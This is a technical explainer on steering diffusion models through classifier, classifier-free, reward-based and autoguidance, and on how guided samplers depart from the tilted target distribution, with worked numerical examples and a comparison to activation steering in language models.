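# Guidance and Composition in Diffusion Models, Compared with Activation Steering in Language Models

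## How diffusion models generate, and what it means to steer them

A diffusion model generates an image, a sound clip or some other object by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Developers build one by adding noise to real examples and training a neural network to remove it. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* that diffusion now dominates the generation of images, audio and video, and that it is also used in computational biology, robotics and time-series forecasting.

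A diffusion model generates a sample in many steps, and users can intervene at each one. They can add a term that pulls the sample towards something wanted or pushes it away from something unwanted, without changing the trained network. Activation steering, a similar intervention in language models, adds a vector to the network's internal activations as it generates text. How much of what we know about one method applies to the other depends on what the added term or vector does in each.

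### Noising and denoising

Let x₀ be a clean example, say an image written as a long list of pixel values, and let ε be random noise drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. The noisy version at time t is

xₜ = aₜx₀ + σₜε

where aₜ sets how much of the image remains and σₜ how much noise has come in. In one common schedule, which Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, sets out, aₜ = e^(−t/2) and σₜ² = 1 − e^(−t). The image fades while the overall variance stays constant, provided the data have unit scale. For large t almost nothing of x₀ is left, and xₜ is close to pure Gaussian noise, which a computer can draw directly.

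Each training step takes a clean image and a noise level, draws ε, gives the network xₜ and t, and penalises the squared difference between the network's estimate of the noise and ε. Many clean images could have led to the same noisy one, so the network cannot recover ε exactly. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of ε over all those possibilities, weighted by their probability given xₜ. The equation above converts an estimate of the noise into an estimate of the clean image, and vice versa.

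Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* that an average over many candidate images is blurry. At high noise the candidates differ a great deal, so the sampler moves only part of the way to the predicted clean image, then runs the network again on the slightly less noisy result. The denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), which Ho, Jain and Abbeel introduced in 2020, typically needs 1,000 such steps. Early steps settle the overall layout and later ones fill in detail, so a steering term can have quite different effects depending on when it acts.

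### The score

At time t, the noisy data has probability density pₜ(x). The score is the gradient of the density's logarithm, ∇ log pₜ(x). This vector has as many entries as the image and gives the direction in which a small change makes x more probable at that noise level.

Predicting the noise and knowing the score turn out to be the same thing up to a known factor:

∇ log pₜ(x) = −E[ε | xₜ = x] / σₜ

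The right-hand side contains the average noise that the network learns to predict. The two sides are equal because pₜ is a mixture of Gaussians of width σₜ, one centered on each scaled-down clean example aₜx₀. For a single Gaussian, the gradient of the log-density at x is (aₜx₀ − x)/σₜ², which equals −ε/σₜ, where ε is the noise that would have carried that example to x. The gradient for the whole mixture is an average of these terms, weighted by each Gaussian's share of the density at x. By Bayes' rule, that share is the probability that x came from that example, and the network's best guess averages the noise using the same weights.

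The score can depend strongly on the noise level. Suppose the data consist of only two numbers, −1 and +1, equally common, and that aₜ stays at 1. Take the noisy value x = 0.5. With σₜ = 1, the best guess at the clean value is about 0.46 and the score is −0.04, which is hardly any pull. With σₜ = 0.5, the best guess rises to 0.96 and the score to +1.86, a strong pull towards +1.

Learning the score also avoids the need to normalize the probability density. A density has to integrate to one over all possible images, and nobody can compute the constant that ensures this. Taking the logarithm of the density turns the constant into an added term, and taking the gradient removes that term.

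### Random and deterministic samplers

Yang Song and colleagues recast noising as a process in continuous time, and two ways of running it backwards follow. They are easiest to compare when noise enters at a constant rate and the image does not fade. For a small time step h, the random sampler applies

x ← x + h · score + √h · fresh noise

and the deterministic sampler applies

x ← x + (h/2) · score

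The random rule approximates a stochastic differential equation (SDE), and the deterministic rule approximates the probability-flow ordinary differential equation (ODE).

The factor of one half arises because adding noise spreads out a population of samples exactly as a drift of minus half the score would. The deterministic sampler therefore adds half the score to undo the original noising. The random sampler keeps injecting new noise, so it adds another half to cancel the extra spreading.

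If the scores are exact and the ODE and SDE samplers both start from the right noise distribution, their samples have the same density pₜ at every noise level, but their individual paths differ. Under the ODE, the starting noise fixes the final image, while under the SDE, one starting point can lead to many images. For this reason, Lu warns against swapping the two freely. The argument that their densities match also requires the field to be the true score of this one noising process, so it no longer guarantees that the two samplers draw from the same distribution once someone adds a steering term to the score.

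### Conditions and energies

Most image generators accept a condition c, such as a text prompt or a class label. Running the network with c gives a conditional prediction, and running it with the condition left blank gives an unconditional one. Through the conversion above, these amount to two scores, ∇ log pₜ(x|c) and ∇ log pₜ(x). Bayes' rule relates them:

∇ log pₜ(x|c) − ∇ log pₜ(x) = ∇ log pₜ(c|x)

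The difference between the two predictions therefore points towards noisy images from which the condition is easier to infer. Classifier-free guidance, the standard way of steering image generators, adds a multiple of this difference at each step.

Energies are convenient for combining several requirements. The energy of a point x is E(x) = −log p(x) + constant, so p(x) is proportional to e^(−E(x)) and probable points have low energy. The score is −∇E(x), which points downhill in energy. Adding two energies multiplies their densities, because e^(−E₁) · e^(−E₂) = e^(−(E₁+E₂)), and it also adds their scores.

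When two probability densities are multiplied, a point with almost no density under one has almost none under the product, however probable the other makes it. For example, the product of two Gaussian densities with variance 1, centred at 0 and 2, is, once normalised, a Gaussian centred at 1 with variance ½. Their average instead keeps both original centres and is wider than either Gaussian.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, applied this reading to trained diffusion networks. They combined several predictions during generation to produce images that match several descriptions at once, without further training. They acknowledge that the analogy is incomplete, because a network outputs a vector field that need not be the gradient of any energy. They respond that earlier work explicitly parameterised the network as the gradient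 of an energy and found similar performance. That is reassuring about image quality, but it does not establish that the density formulas hold exactly for an ordinary network.

### Language models: probabilities, logits and activations

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives the next-token probabilities. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

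A logit is a token's log-probability up to a constant shared by all tokens, so it can be read as a negative energy for the next token. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Changes to individual logits therefore have an exact meaning. Adding 1 to a single logit multiplies the odds of that token by e, about 2.7.

The logits come out of a stack of layers. For each position in the text a transformer, the standard architecture, maintains a vector known as the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a communication channel that the parts of the network share. Each layer reads the vector and adds its own contribution:

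hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attention update + feed-forward update

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes it in this form. The attention update brings in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward update works on the current position alone. After the last layer, the network normalises the vector and multiplies it by a matrix to obtain the logits. The model's activations are the values of all these vectors on a given input.

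Engineers can intervene at either end of this process. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) surveys earlier methods of both kinds. DExperts alters the next-token distribution by combining an "expert" with an "anti-expert" model, while Inference-Time Intervention alters activations inside the attention heads. The effect of a logit edit on the next token can be calculated with simple arithmetic, but no comparably simple rule gives the effect of an edit to the residual stream halfway through the model, because that edit passes through every remaining layer before it reaches the logits.

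### Steering at inference time

Researchers use the word "steering" in more than one sense. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways of adapting a trained language model: fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations while the model runs. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses the same narrow meaning and notes that others also apply the word to prompting and instruction following.

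Steering at inference time, defined broadly enough to include diffusion models, means changing a model's output by altering its computation as it runs, without changing its weights. In a diffusion model, steering usually changes the score at each denoising step. In a language model, it usually adds a steering vector to the activations or changes the logits. However, the method does not depend strictly on the kind of model. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) adds steering vectors to the hidden states of image generators.

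Any such method invites three questions:

1. What distribution did the user request?
2. What distribution do the samples actually follow?
3. What does the change cost?

The distribution matters here because a single good sample reveals little about a method. Suppose 10% of a model's images show a dog and a user wants more of them. One precise request is to multiply the density of every dog image by nine and then renormalise. Half of the images would then show dogs, and each breed would keep its share among the dogs. Lu treats such requests as "tilts" of the original distribution, which reweight its outputs according to a reward. A tilt that makes some outputs more likely must make others less likely. Lai and colleagues stress that lowering the energy in one region draws probability away from the rest, because the total must remain one.

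Specifying a target density does not ensure that a sampler draws from it. In *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, Jiang and Ma (2026) point out that each step of classifier-free guidance uses the score of a well-defined density. Contrary to a common assumption they describe, the finished samples generally do not follow that density, because the effect of the added term builds up along the whole path from noise to image.

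Steering can reduce mainly two things: fidelity, which is how good each sample is and how well it matches the condition, and diversity, which is how much of the range of valid outputs the samples cover. Guidance as practitioners use it generally increases fidelity but reduces diversity, and Pfrommer and colleagues analyse how strong guidance concentrates samples around particular outputs. Some loss follows from the request itself, as when a user asks for a narrower distribution and gets one. The rest occurs because the sampler misses its target, and a better sampler could in principle recover it. In the dog example, if half the images in a batch show dogs but nearly all the dogs are Labradors, the batch has lost a variety of breeds that the user didn't ask to give up.

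### Why compare the two

Diffusion is a useful model of behavioural steering because its steering terms have an explicit meaning in terms of probability densities. Given exact scores, one can write down the density an added term corresponds to, derive what the sampler should draw, and compare that with what it does draw. The same questions apply to activation steering, because a steered language model still assigns a probability to every possible text, the product of its next-token probabilities. But a steering vector does not come with a formula for the intended distribution, so people mostly find out what it does by trying it.

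According to the review of earlier work in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, several groups have found activation steering fragile and highly sensitive to its strength, and one fixed strength often works poorly across different inputs. Ostermann and colleagues rate the evidence as mixed on whether several steering interventions can work together without harmful interactions. These difficulties resemble those of setting guidance strengths and combining conditions in diffusion models, but the causes may differ.

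An image generator refines one object of fixed size and can revise any pixel until the last step, whereas a language model fixes each token before it computes the next. When the model works as an agent, some of those tokens are commands that change files or send messages, and the results become part of the input for everything that follows. A small shift in next-token probabilities can therefore grow over a long task, which has no counterpart in a single image. Any lesson from diffusion about strength, exclusion or conflicting requests needs to be tested on language models before anyone applies it to them.

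## Building a steering signal for one condition

The simplest request to an image generator specifies a single condition, such as the class "corgi". Four methods for turning such a request into a steering term appeared between 2021 and 2024. Each derives the term from a different source: a separate classifier, the generator itself, a reward function, or a weaker copy of the generator.

### Classifier guidance

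Rearranged, the earlier relation from Bayes' rule splits the score of noisy corgi images into two parts:

∇ log pₜ(x|c) = ∇ log pₜ(x) + ∇ log pₜ(c|x)

An unconditional diffusion model supplies the first part. The second is the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for c with respect to the pixels, which gives the small change to the image that most raises the probability of "corgi". In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) trained a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and added its gradient at every denoising step. They had to train it on images at all noise levels, because a classifier trained only on clean photographs gives little useful guidance on an image that is mostly noise.

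In the deterministic sampler, they replaced the noise prediction ε(x) with

ε(x) − s · σₜ · ∇ log pₜ(c|x)

where s is a scale factor. The random sampler draws each new image from a Gaussian, and there they shifted the mean by s times the Gaussian's covariance times the same gradient. This shift assumes that log pₜ(c|x) is nearly linear over the short distance of one step. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function moves its centre and leaves its width alone.

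Bayes' rule implies that s = 1 is the correct value, but in practice it was too weak. With an unconditional generator and s = 1, the classifier gave the finished samples a probability of about 50% for the intended class, but they did not look like that class. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares image features of generated and real pictures and is lower when they are closer, worsened from 26.2 without guidance to 33.0. At s = 10, FID fell to 12.0 and the classifier's probabilities rose to nearly 100%. Guidance worked better still with a generator that already took the class as an input, where s = 1 lowered FID from 10.9 to 4.6.

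### Classifier-free guidance

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) raises two objections to classifier guidance. It requires training an extra classifier, because existing classifiers can't be used. It also resembles an adversarial attack, which alters an image along a classifier's gradient until the classifier's output changes, regardless of what the image shows. Because FID is computed from a classifier's features, guidance might have been improving the FID score more than the images.

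Their alternative reads the same relation the other way round: a model that can predict both the conditional and the unconditional score needs no classifier. Putting the difference between the two scores in place of the classifier's gradient gives

guided score = ∇ log pₜ(x) + γ[∇ log pₜ(x|c) − ∇ log pₜ(x)]

or, in terms of the noise predictions,

ε̃ = ε(x) + γ[ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

The guidance weight γ sets how far the sampler moves from the unconditional prediction toward the conditional one. At γ = 0 the sampler ignores the condition, at γ = 1 it uses the conditional prediction, and above 1 it extrapolates past that prediction.

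Papers write γ in different ways. Ho and Salimans use (1 + w)ε(x, c) − wε(x), which is the same rule with γ = 1 + w. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (Zhao and Schwing, 2025) uses w for γ itself, so "w = 3" means γ = 4 in the first paper and γ = 3 in the second. The scale s of classifier guidance corresponds to γ = s when the generator is unconditional and to γ = 1 + s when it already takes the condition as an input. Dhariwal and Nichol's result of 4.6 therefore corresponds to γ = 2.

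One network can learn both predictions. During training, Ho and Salimans randomly replaced some class labels with a blank token. The network learns to average over images of a class when given its label, and over all images when given the blank, which gives the unconditional score. Blanking 10% or 20% of the labels worked about equally well, while blanking half was consistently worse. Blanking doesn't necessarily harm the conditional predictions. Zhao and Schwing retrained an existing generator with this method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and at γ = 1 obtained an FID of 1.850, compared with 1.849 for the original.

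On ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, Ho and Salimans reached an FID of 2.43 at γ = 1.3, compared with 2.97 for classifier guidance. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because each step runs the generator twice. When they halved the number of steps to compensate, their best FID was 3.02. Still, guidance without a classifier gradient gave a similar trade-off between fidelity and diversity, which is good evidence that the gains from classifier guidance did not come merely from fooling a classifier.

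The derivation holds for exact scores, but Ho and Salimans point out that the difference learned by an ordinary network is not in general the gradient of any classifier.

### One guided step in numbers

Take again the data that consist only of −1 and +1, equally common, and a sampler at x = 0.5 with σ = 1. The condition is "+1". Without it, the best guess at the clean value is 0.46 and the noise estimate is (0.5 − 0.46)/1 = 0.04. With it, the clean value is certainly 1, so the noise estimate is −0.50. The difference is −0.54. An exact classifier would give "+1" a probability of 73% at this point, with a log-probability gradient of +0.54, so the two routes agree. (The score and the noise estimate have opposite signs.)

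The deterministic sampler now moves to σ = 0.5 by adding half of the estimated noise back to the estimated clean value:

| γ | Guided noise estimate | Implied clean value | x after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 3 | −1.58 | 2.08 | 1.29 |

At γ = 3, the sampler moves toward a clean value of 2.08, which does not exist in the data. The error is harmless in this example because at x = 1.29 and σ = 0.5, the unconditional model already predicts a clean value of almost exactly 1. The two predictions differ by about 0.0001, so the next step moves toward 1 whatever γ is. An overshoot can persist more easily in images. Ho and Salimans noticed saturated colours in samples at γ = 4.

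The guidance term is thus large while the sample's condition is still uncertain and close to zero once the sample is clearly on one side. Zhao and Schwing describe both kinds of guidance as pushing samples away from the decision boundary, the region where a classifier cannot tell the classes apart. In their experiments with narrow clusters around −1 and +1, the paths from noise to data were fairly straight without guidance and bent away from the midpoint as the guidance weight increased.

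They also swapped the classifier while keeping the starting noise and the unconditional generator the same. With a linear classifier at s = 1, a sizeable share of the samples meant for one cluster ended up in the other. The quality of the steering signal can therefore determine the outcome even when the generator is good.

The derivation of classifier guidance assumes that the noising process is the same with and without the condition. This holds by construction in an ordinary diffusion model, where the added noise does not depend on the label. Zhao and Schwing question the derivation. They trained a conditional model and an unconditional model with a classifier, and found that the two follow different paths. The difference more likely comes from learning errors and the finite number of steps, so it is more a practical problem than a flaw in Bayes' rule.

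### Rewards on the predicted clean image

Some wishes have no label. A user may want a picture that people will find attractive, or one whose layout matches a given map, and may have a program that scores finished images for it. Call the score a reward, r(x₀), and suppose that the user wants to sample in proportion to p(x₀)e^(r(x₀)). Adding noise to this target gives a density proportional to pₜ(x) · E[e^(r(x₀)) | xₜ = x], so the exact steering term is

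∇ log E[e^(r(x₀)) | xₜ = x]

The expectation averages over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. Classifier guidance is the special case r(x₀) = log p(c|x₀), where the expectation equals pₜ(c|x). A classifier trained on noisy images learns that average in advance.

For an arbitrary reward, the average over possible completed images is unknown, and computing it at each step would require generating many of them. Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, used a shortcut that earlier work had tried on simpler problems. They fed the network's current estimate of the clean image, x̂₀, to an ordinary face recogniser, object detector or segmentation network, and differentiated the result with respect to the noisy image. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) reports that most guidance methods for rewards rely on this gradient.

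Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards*, break the shortcut into two replacements:

log E[e^(r(x₀))] → E[r(x₀)] → r(x̂₀)

The first moves the logarithm inside the average, and the second replaces the average reward with the reward of the average image. Both can go wrong in the two-point example at x = 0.5 and σ = 1:

- Let r(x₀) = x₀. The second replacement is then exact, because the reward is linear, but the first is not. The shortcut gives a gradient of 0.79, and the correct one is 0.44.
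- Let r(x₀) = x₀². Both possible clean values earn a reward of 1, so the user has asked for no change and the correct gradient is zero. The shortcut evaluates the reward at x̂₀ = 0.46, a value that never occurs in the data, and pushes x towards +1 with a gradient of 0.73.

The error shrinks as the noise falls. At σ = 0.3, the spurious push in the second case drops to about 0.001. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) reports the same pattern for a trained model on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, where the one-step prediction was accurate at low noise and essentially random at high noise. This is a problem because the high-noise steps determine the layout.

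According to *Decoupled Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems on Function Spaces* (2026), the shortcut is exact at every noise level only when the likelihood, which here is e^r, is an affine function of the clean sample. An estimated reward with a small error can still steer the sampler badly, because the sampler uses only the estimate's gradient. *Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion* (2025) notes that an estimate can be close in value and still have a poor gradient.

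Increasing the strength does not fix this. Bansal and colleagues found that a strong reward term could move the image off-manifold, where the denoiser's predictions are unreliable, faster than the denoiser could bring it back. Lowering the strength did not always help either, because for complex rewards sometimes no setting gave both a realistic image and a good match. They got better images by adding fresh noise after a step and repeating the step, up to ten times in one demonstration, which took correspondingly more compute.

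Developers can also get a better gradient through extra training or computation. They can train the reward model on noisy images, an option that *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (2025) mentions but rejects because it aims to avoid training. Or they can draw several possible clean images at each step and average over them, as *Steepest Guidance* (2026) does, although it notes that such sampling is often computationally demanding.

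### Autoguidance

Classifier-free guidance improves image quality and makes images more typical of the condition, but Bayes' rule explains only the second effect. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras et al., 2024) attributes the improvement in quality to the weakness of the unconditional model. This model has a harder task because it must cover every class, and it usually gets only a small part of the training. For the generator studied in the paper, the FID (lower is better) was 2.56 with class labels and 11.67 without. The unconditional model spreads its probability more widely around the real data, so the log ratio of the conditional density to the unconditional density falls with distance from the data. Guidance follows the gradient of this log ratio, which pulls stray samples back toward the data.

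If the gain in quality comes from the reference being worse, the reference need not be unconditional. Karras and colleagues gave both models the same condition and made the reference smaller and less trained:

guided prediction = weak(x, c) + γ[main(x, c) − weak(x, c)]

This method is called autoguidance. On ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels, classifier-free guidance improved the FID from 2.56 to 2.23, and autoguidance improved it to 1.34 at γ = 2.1, using a reference model with one-sixteenth of the main model's training. Autoguidance also works without a condition, where it improved the FID from 11.67 to 3.86.

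The two models have to make the same kind of mistake. Karras and colleagues tested this by deliberately damaging a good generator. When they applied 5% dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) to the main model and 10% to the reference, guidance improved the FID from 4.98 to 2.55, about the same as the undamaged model's. Adding input noise to both models gave a similar recovery. When one model had dropout and the other had input noise, guidance didn't help at any strength.

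Both predictions in autoguidance use the same prompt, so their difference does not specifically steer the image toward that prompt. Autoguidance improves image quality, but closer adherence to the text requires another signal. Partly for this reason, Karras and colleagues blended autoguidance with classifier-free guidance on a text-to-image model.

Training the small reference added between 3.6% and 11% to the training compute in their examples. For large public generators, the obstacle was that suitable early snapshots did not exist. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) avoids the second model by running the main network twice, once normally and once with dropout switched on. This is convenient, but it is in tension with the earlier finding by Karras and colleagues that references made by damaging an otherwise intact main model did not work at all.

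### Choosing among them

| Method | Needs | Extra work per step | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier guidance | Labels and a classifier trained on noisy images | Forward and backward pass through the classifier | A poor classifier steers samples to the wrong class |
| Classifier-free guidance | A generator trained with some conditions blanked | Second forward pass through the generator | Overshoot, with saturated colours and simplified images |
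| Reward gradient | A differentiable reward for clean images | Backward pass through the reward model and the whole generator | Misleading gradients at high noise, off-manifold images |
| Autoguidance | A weaker model with the same kinds of error | Forward pass through the weaker model | No gain if the errors differ |

Classifier guidance is now mainly of historical interest for image generation. *RadAG* (Jeon and Kim, 2026) still calls classifier-free guidance the dominant approach, but its use is not universal. Jeon and Kim used it with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium but ran FLUX.2-klein, which Black Forest Labs introduced in January 2026, in four steps without it.

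Recent methods also combine earlier techniques. Perturbed-attention guidance (PAG) builds its weak reference by disabling one attention map in the generator, so that each part of the image attends only to itself. This needs no training, but it isn't tailored to any particular condition. In Jeon and Kim's tests on the smaller FLUX.2-klein model, PAG slightly lowered PickScore, a reward model's estimate of human preference, from 22.9 to 22.4.

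RadAG uses a reward to choose the damage. It computes how the reward of the predicted clean image depends on the attention in one late block, changes that attention so that the reward falls, and extrapolates away from the resulting prediction. The backward pass can stop at that block, which made computing the gradient more than six times faster than differentiating through the whole generator. PickScore rose to 25.3, compared with 23.0 for the standard reward gradient, in 30 to 40% less time. Generating an image still took about three times as long as without guidance, 1.9 seconds against 0.6. RadAG also relies on the same one-step estimate of the clean image, so the errors at high noise remain. Because a sampler can raise the reward it follows without improving the picture, the scores it did not optimise are more informative, and RadAG's gains on these were smaller. On CLIP score, which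 measures how well image and text match, it reached 26.8 from a baseline of 26.5, while PAG, which uses no reward, reached 27.0.

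## What a guided sampler actually draws from

The density whose score guidance uses at each noise level is the noisy conditional density to the power γ, multiplied by the noisy unconditional density to the power 1 − γ. With no noise left, this becomes

p(x|c)^γ p(x)^(1−γ)

up to a normalising constant. This is the tilted distribution. By Bayes' rule it is also proportional to p(x) · p(c|x)^γ, so it reweights the model's ordinary output by how recognisable the condition is in each sample. Finished samples generally do not follow it, an observation that Pfrommer and colleagues trace to work by Yilun Du and colleagues in 2023.

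To draw from the tilted distribution, a diffusion sampler needs the scores of that distribution with noise added. Guidance instead tilts the noisy versions of the conditional and unconditional distributions. The order of tilting and adding noise matters because adding noise averages a density over neighbouring points, and averaging does not commute with taking powers. For example, if two neighbouring points have densities 1 and 3, averaging and then squaring gives 4, while squaring and then averaging gives 5.

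Two pairs of Gaussians show how much this can matter. In both, the guidance weight is γ = 3, the scores are exact, and the data are not scaled down as noise is added. The noise variance is v = σ².

### Two Gaussians with the same width

Let the conditional distribution be N(2, 1), a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1, and the reference N(0, 1). The logarithm of the tilted density is

−3(x − 2)²/2 + 2x²/2 = −(x − 6)²/2 + constant

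so the tilted distribution is N(6, 1).

Noise of variance v widens both Gaussians to variance 1 + v, and the guided score becomes

3(2 − x)/(1 + v) − 2(0 − x)/(1 + v) = (6 − x)/(1 + v)

This is exactly the score of N(6, 1) with noise of variance v added. Tilting and noising commute in this example, so both the random and the deterministic sampler approach N(6, 1) as the starting noise grows. Deterministic sampling from σ = 80 gives a mean of 5.93 and a variance very close to 1.

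The samples are nevertheless far from ordinary examples of the condition. Their mean is 6, four standard deviations above the conditional mean of 2. Only about one conditional sample in 32,000 exceeds 6, but half of the guided samples do. A better sampler would not help, because this one already draws from the distribution that the formula defines.

### Two Gaussians with the same centre

Now let the conditional distribution be N(0, 1) and the reference N(0, 2). At γ = 3, the log-density of the tilted distribution is −3x²/2 + 2x²/4 = −x², up to a constant, so its variance is 0.5. For general γ the variance is 2/(γ + 1).

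With noise, the two variances become 1 + v and 2 + v, and the guided score is

−3x/(1 + v) + 2x/(2 + v)

The deterministic sampler moves x by half the score for each unit of noise variance removed. Solving the resulting differential equation shows that x is proportional to (1 + v)^(3/2)/(2 + v), so the variance of the samples is proportional to (1 + v)³/(2 + v)². At high noise this ratio is close to v, which matches the starting noise. At v = 0 it is 1/4, so the final samples have half the variance of the tilted distribution.

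The gap opens gradually on the way down:

| Noise variance v | Tilted distribution with noise added | Density whose score guidance uses | Actual samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.50 | 9.43 | 9.24 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The last three columns are variances. At v = 0 the guided score is correct for the tilted distribution, but by then the samples are too tightly packed and no steps remain to spread them out.

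The same calculation works for any two one-dimensional Gaussians with a common mean. Tilting extrapolates the reciprocal of the variance from the reference past the conditional, while the deterministic sampler extrapolates the logarithm of the variance. In this example the sampler's variance is 2^(1−γ), which shrinks much faster than the tilted variance as γ grows.

*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) solves this example for both samplers. It gives the same variance of 2^(1−γ) for the deterministic sampler and (2 − 2^(2−2γ))/(2γ − 1) for the random one, which is 0.39 at γ = 3. The two samplers would agree without guidance, but guidance makes them draw from different distributions, neither of which is the tilted one. At γ = 7 the variances are 0.25 for the tilted distribution, 0.15 for the random sampler and 0.016 for the deterministic one. Simulations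 with an exact denoiser matched the formulas.

A second example shows that guidance need not produce even a rescaled version of the tilted distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran placed two equally common clusters of variance 1 at −3 and +3 and guided towards the one at −3. The clusters hardly overlap, so tilting leaves the chosen cluster almost unchanged. But the random sampler produced a cluster with a displaced mean, and the deterministic sampler's output was displaced and lopsided.

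### The random sampler as predictor and corrector

Although the random sampler misses the tilted distribution, its steps have a simple interpretation. Write s_c and s_u for the conditional and unconditional scores. One guided step, apart from any rescaling of the image, adds

h[γs_c + (1 − γ)s_u] + √h · fresh noise

to the sample. The same expression splits into two parts:

- (h/2)s_c
- (h/2)[(2γ − 1)s_c + (2 − 2γ)s_u] + √h · fresh noise

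The first is an ordinary deterministic step for the conditional distribution, without guidance. The second is a step of Langevin dynamics, which samples from a density by repeatedly moving a little along its score and adding noise. The density here is again tilted, but with 2γ − 1 in place of γ. Bradley and Nakkiran call the first part a predictor, because it moves the sample to the next noise level, and the second a corrector, because it adjusts the sample at that level.

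At γ = 3 the corrector uses the tilted density for a weight of 5. In the example with a common centre, that density has a final variance of 2/(5 + 1) = 0.33. Langevin dynamics would need many steps at the same noise level to reach that density, but guidance takes only one before the noise falls again. The sampler's final variance is 0.39, between the tilted density's 0.33 and the conditional distribution's 1.

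Bradley and Nakkiran also tried the split on Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model. For the prompt "photograph of a cat eating sushi using chopsticks", 200 guided random steps gave images similar to those from 100 predictor steps, each with one corrector step. More corrector steps generally improved image quality, sometimes even at γ = 1, and strengthened the guidance, as one would expect if a single step falls well short of its target. The paper presents these images as a check on the theory, not as a recommended method.

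The equivalence holds only for the random sampler, and only in the limit of small steps. Most practitioners use the deterministic sampler. Bradley and Nakkiran leave open why the two samplers' outputs tend to look alike on real images when they differ so much in the examples. Overlap between clusters may be one reason, because in a test with three clusters, widening them so that they overlapped more brought the two samplers' outputs closer together.

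### The exact correction for the deterministic sampler

Jiang and Ma derived the missing factor for the deterministic sampler. Its output is proportional to

p(x|c)^γ p(x)^(1−γ) · exp(−½γ(γ − 1)A(x))

Here A(x) measures how much the two scores disagreed along the path that led to x. To compute it, one follows the guided path backwards from x to pure noise, takes the squared length of the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores at each point, and adds these up over the noise variance:

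A(x) = ∫ ‖∇ log pᵥ(Xᵥ|c) − ∇ log pᵥ(Xᵥ)‖² dv

where Xᵥ is the position of the path at noise variance v. (For a general noising schedule, the squared difference carries a weight equal to the rate at which noise enters.)

The factor arises because the tilted densities at successive noise levels do not form a noising process. Moving from one density to the next would require removing probability in some places and adding it in others, at a rate that depends on the squared score difference. An ordinary sampler can only move samples, not delete or duplicate them, so the discrepancy accumulates. Some methods compensate by deleting and duplicating samples, and they become important when a user combines several conditions.

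For γ above 1, the factor lowers the weight of outcomes whose paths ran through regions where the two scores differed strongly. In the example with a common centre, the score difference at x is −x/((1 + v)(2 + v)), and integrating its square along the guided paths gives A(x) = x²/3. At γ = 3 the factor is e^(−x²). The tilted density is also proportional to e^(−x²), so their product is proportional to e^(−2x²), a Gaussian with variance 0.25, as before. Relative to the centre, the factor reduces the weight of an outcome at x = 1 to 37% of its weight under the tilted density, and that of an outcome at x = 2 to less than 2%.

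The penalty is zero at γ = 0 and γ = 1, where the sampler neither extrapolates nor interpolates. Between those values its sign reverses, and the samples are more spread out than the tilted distribution. The penalty also has no effect if the score difference at each noise level is the same for every x, because every outcome is then scaled by the same factor, which normalisation cancels. This is true of the two Gaussians of equal width, whose score difference is 2/(1 + v) for every x.

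Jiang and Ma tested the formula on ten points spaced evenly around a circle, with a condition that made each of four adjacent points twice as likely as each of the other six. They drew 200,000 samples per setting, with γ between 3 and 9, and found that moving 1% to 2% of the probability would make the samples' distribution match the prediction. The tilted distribution gives the four favoured points equal shares at every γ, but in the samples the rarest of the four appeared two-thirds as often as the most common at γ = 3 and a tenth as often at γ = 9. Of the four, the two at the ends of the arc, next to the less likely points, appeared least often.

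In this test, the sampler causes the whole imbalance among the favoured points, since nothing in the request distinguishes them. The scores were exact, so network error cannot explain it. Nobody knows the exact scores for an image generator, and there the formula is more useful for showing which noise levels contribute most to the distortion. Jiang and Ma used it this way to design a schedule for γ.

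### Which features guidance changes

Guidance can amplify one feature of an image while shrinking another, which cannot happen with a single number. *Towards Understanding the Mechanisms of Classifier-Free Guidance* (Li, Wang and Qu, 2025) analyzes this case by replacing both networks with the best linear denoisers. These use only the mean and covariance of the training images, which amounts to treating each distribution as a single multidimensional Gaussian.

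The guidance term then has the form

((γ − 1)/σ²) · [(I − Sᵤ)(μ_c − μᵤ) + (S_c − Sᵤ)(x − μ_c)]

where μ_c and μᵤ are the conditional and unconditional means. The matrices S_c and Sᵤ describe how much of a noisy image each denoiser keeps. Along a direction in which the clean data have variance λ, a denoiser keeps the fraction λ/(λ + σ²) of the deviation from the mean.

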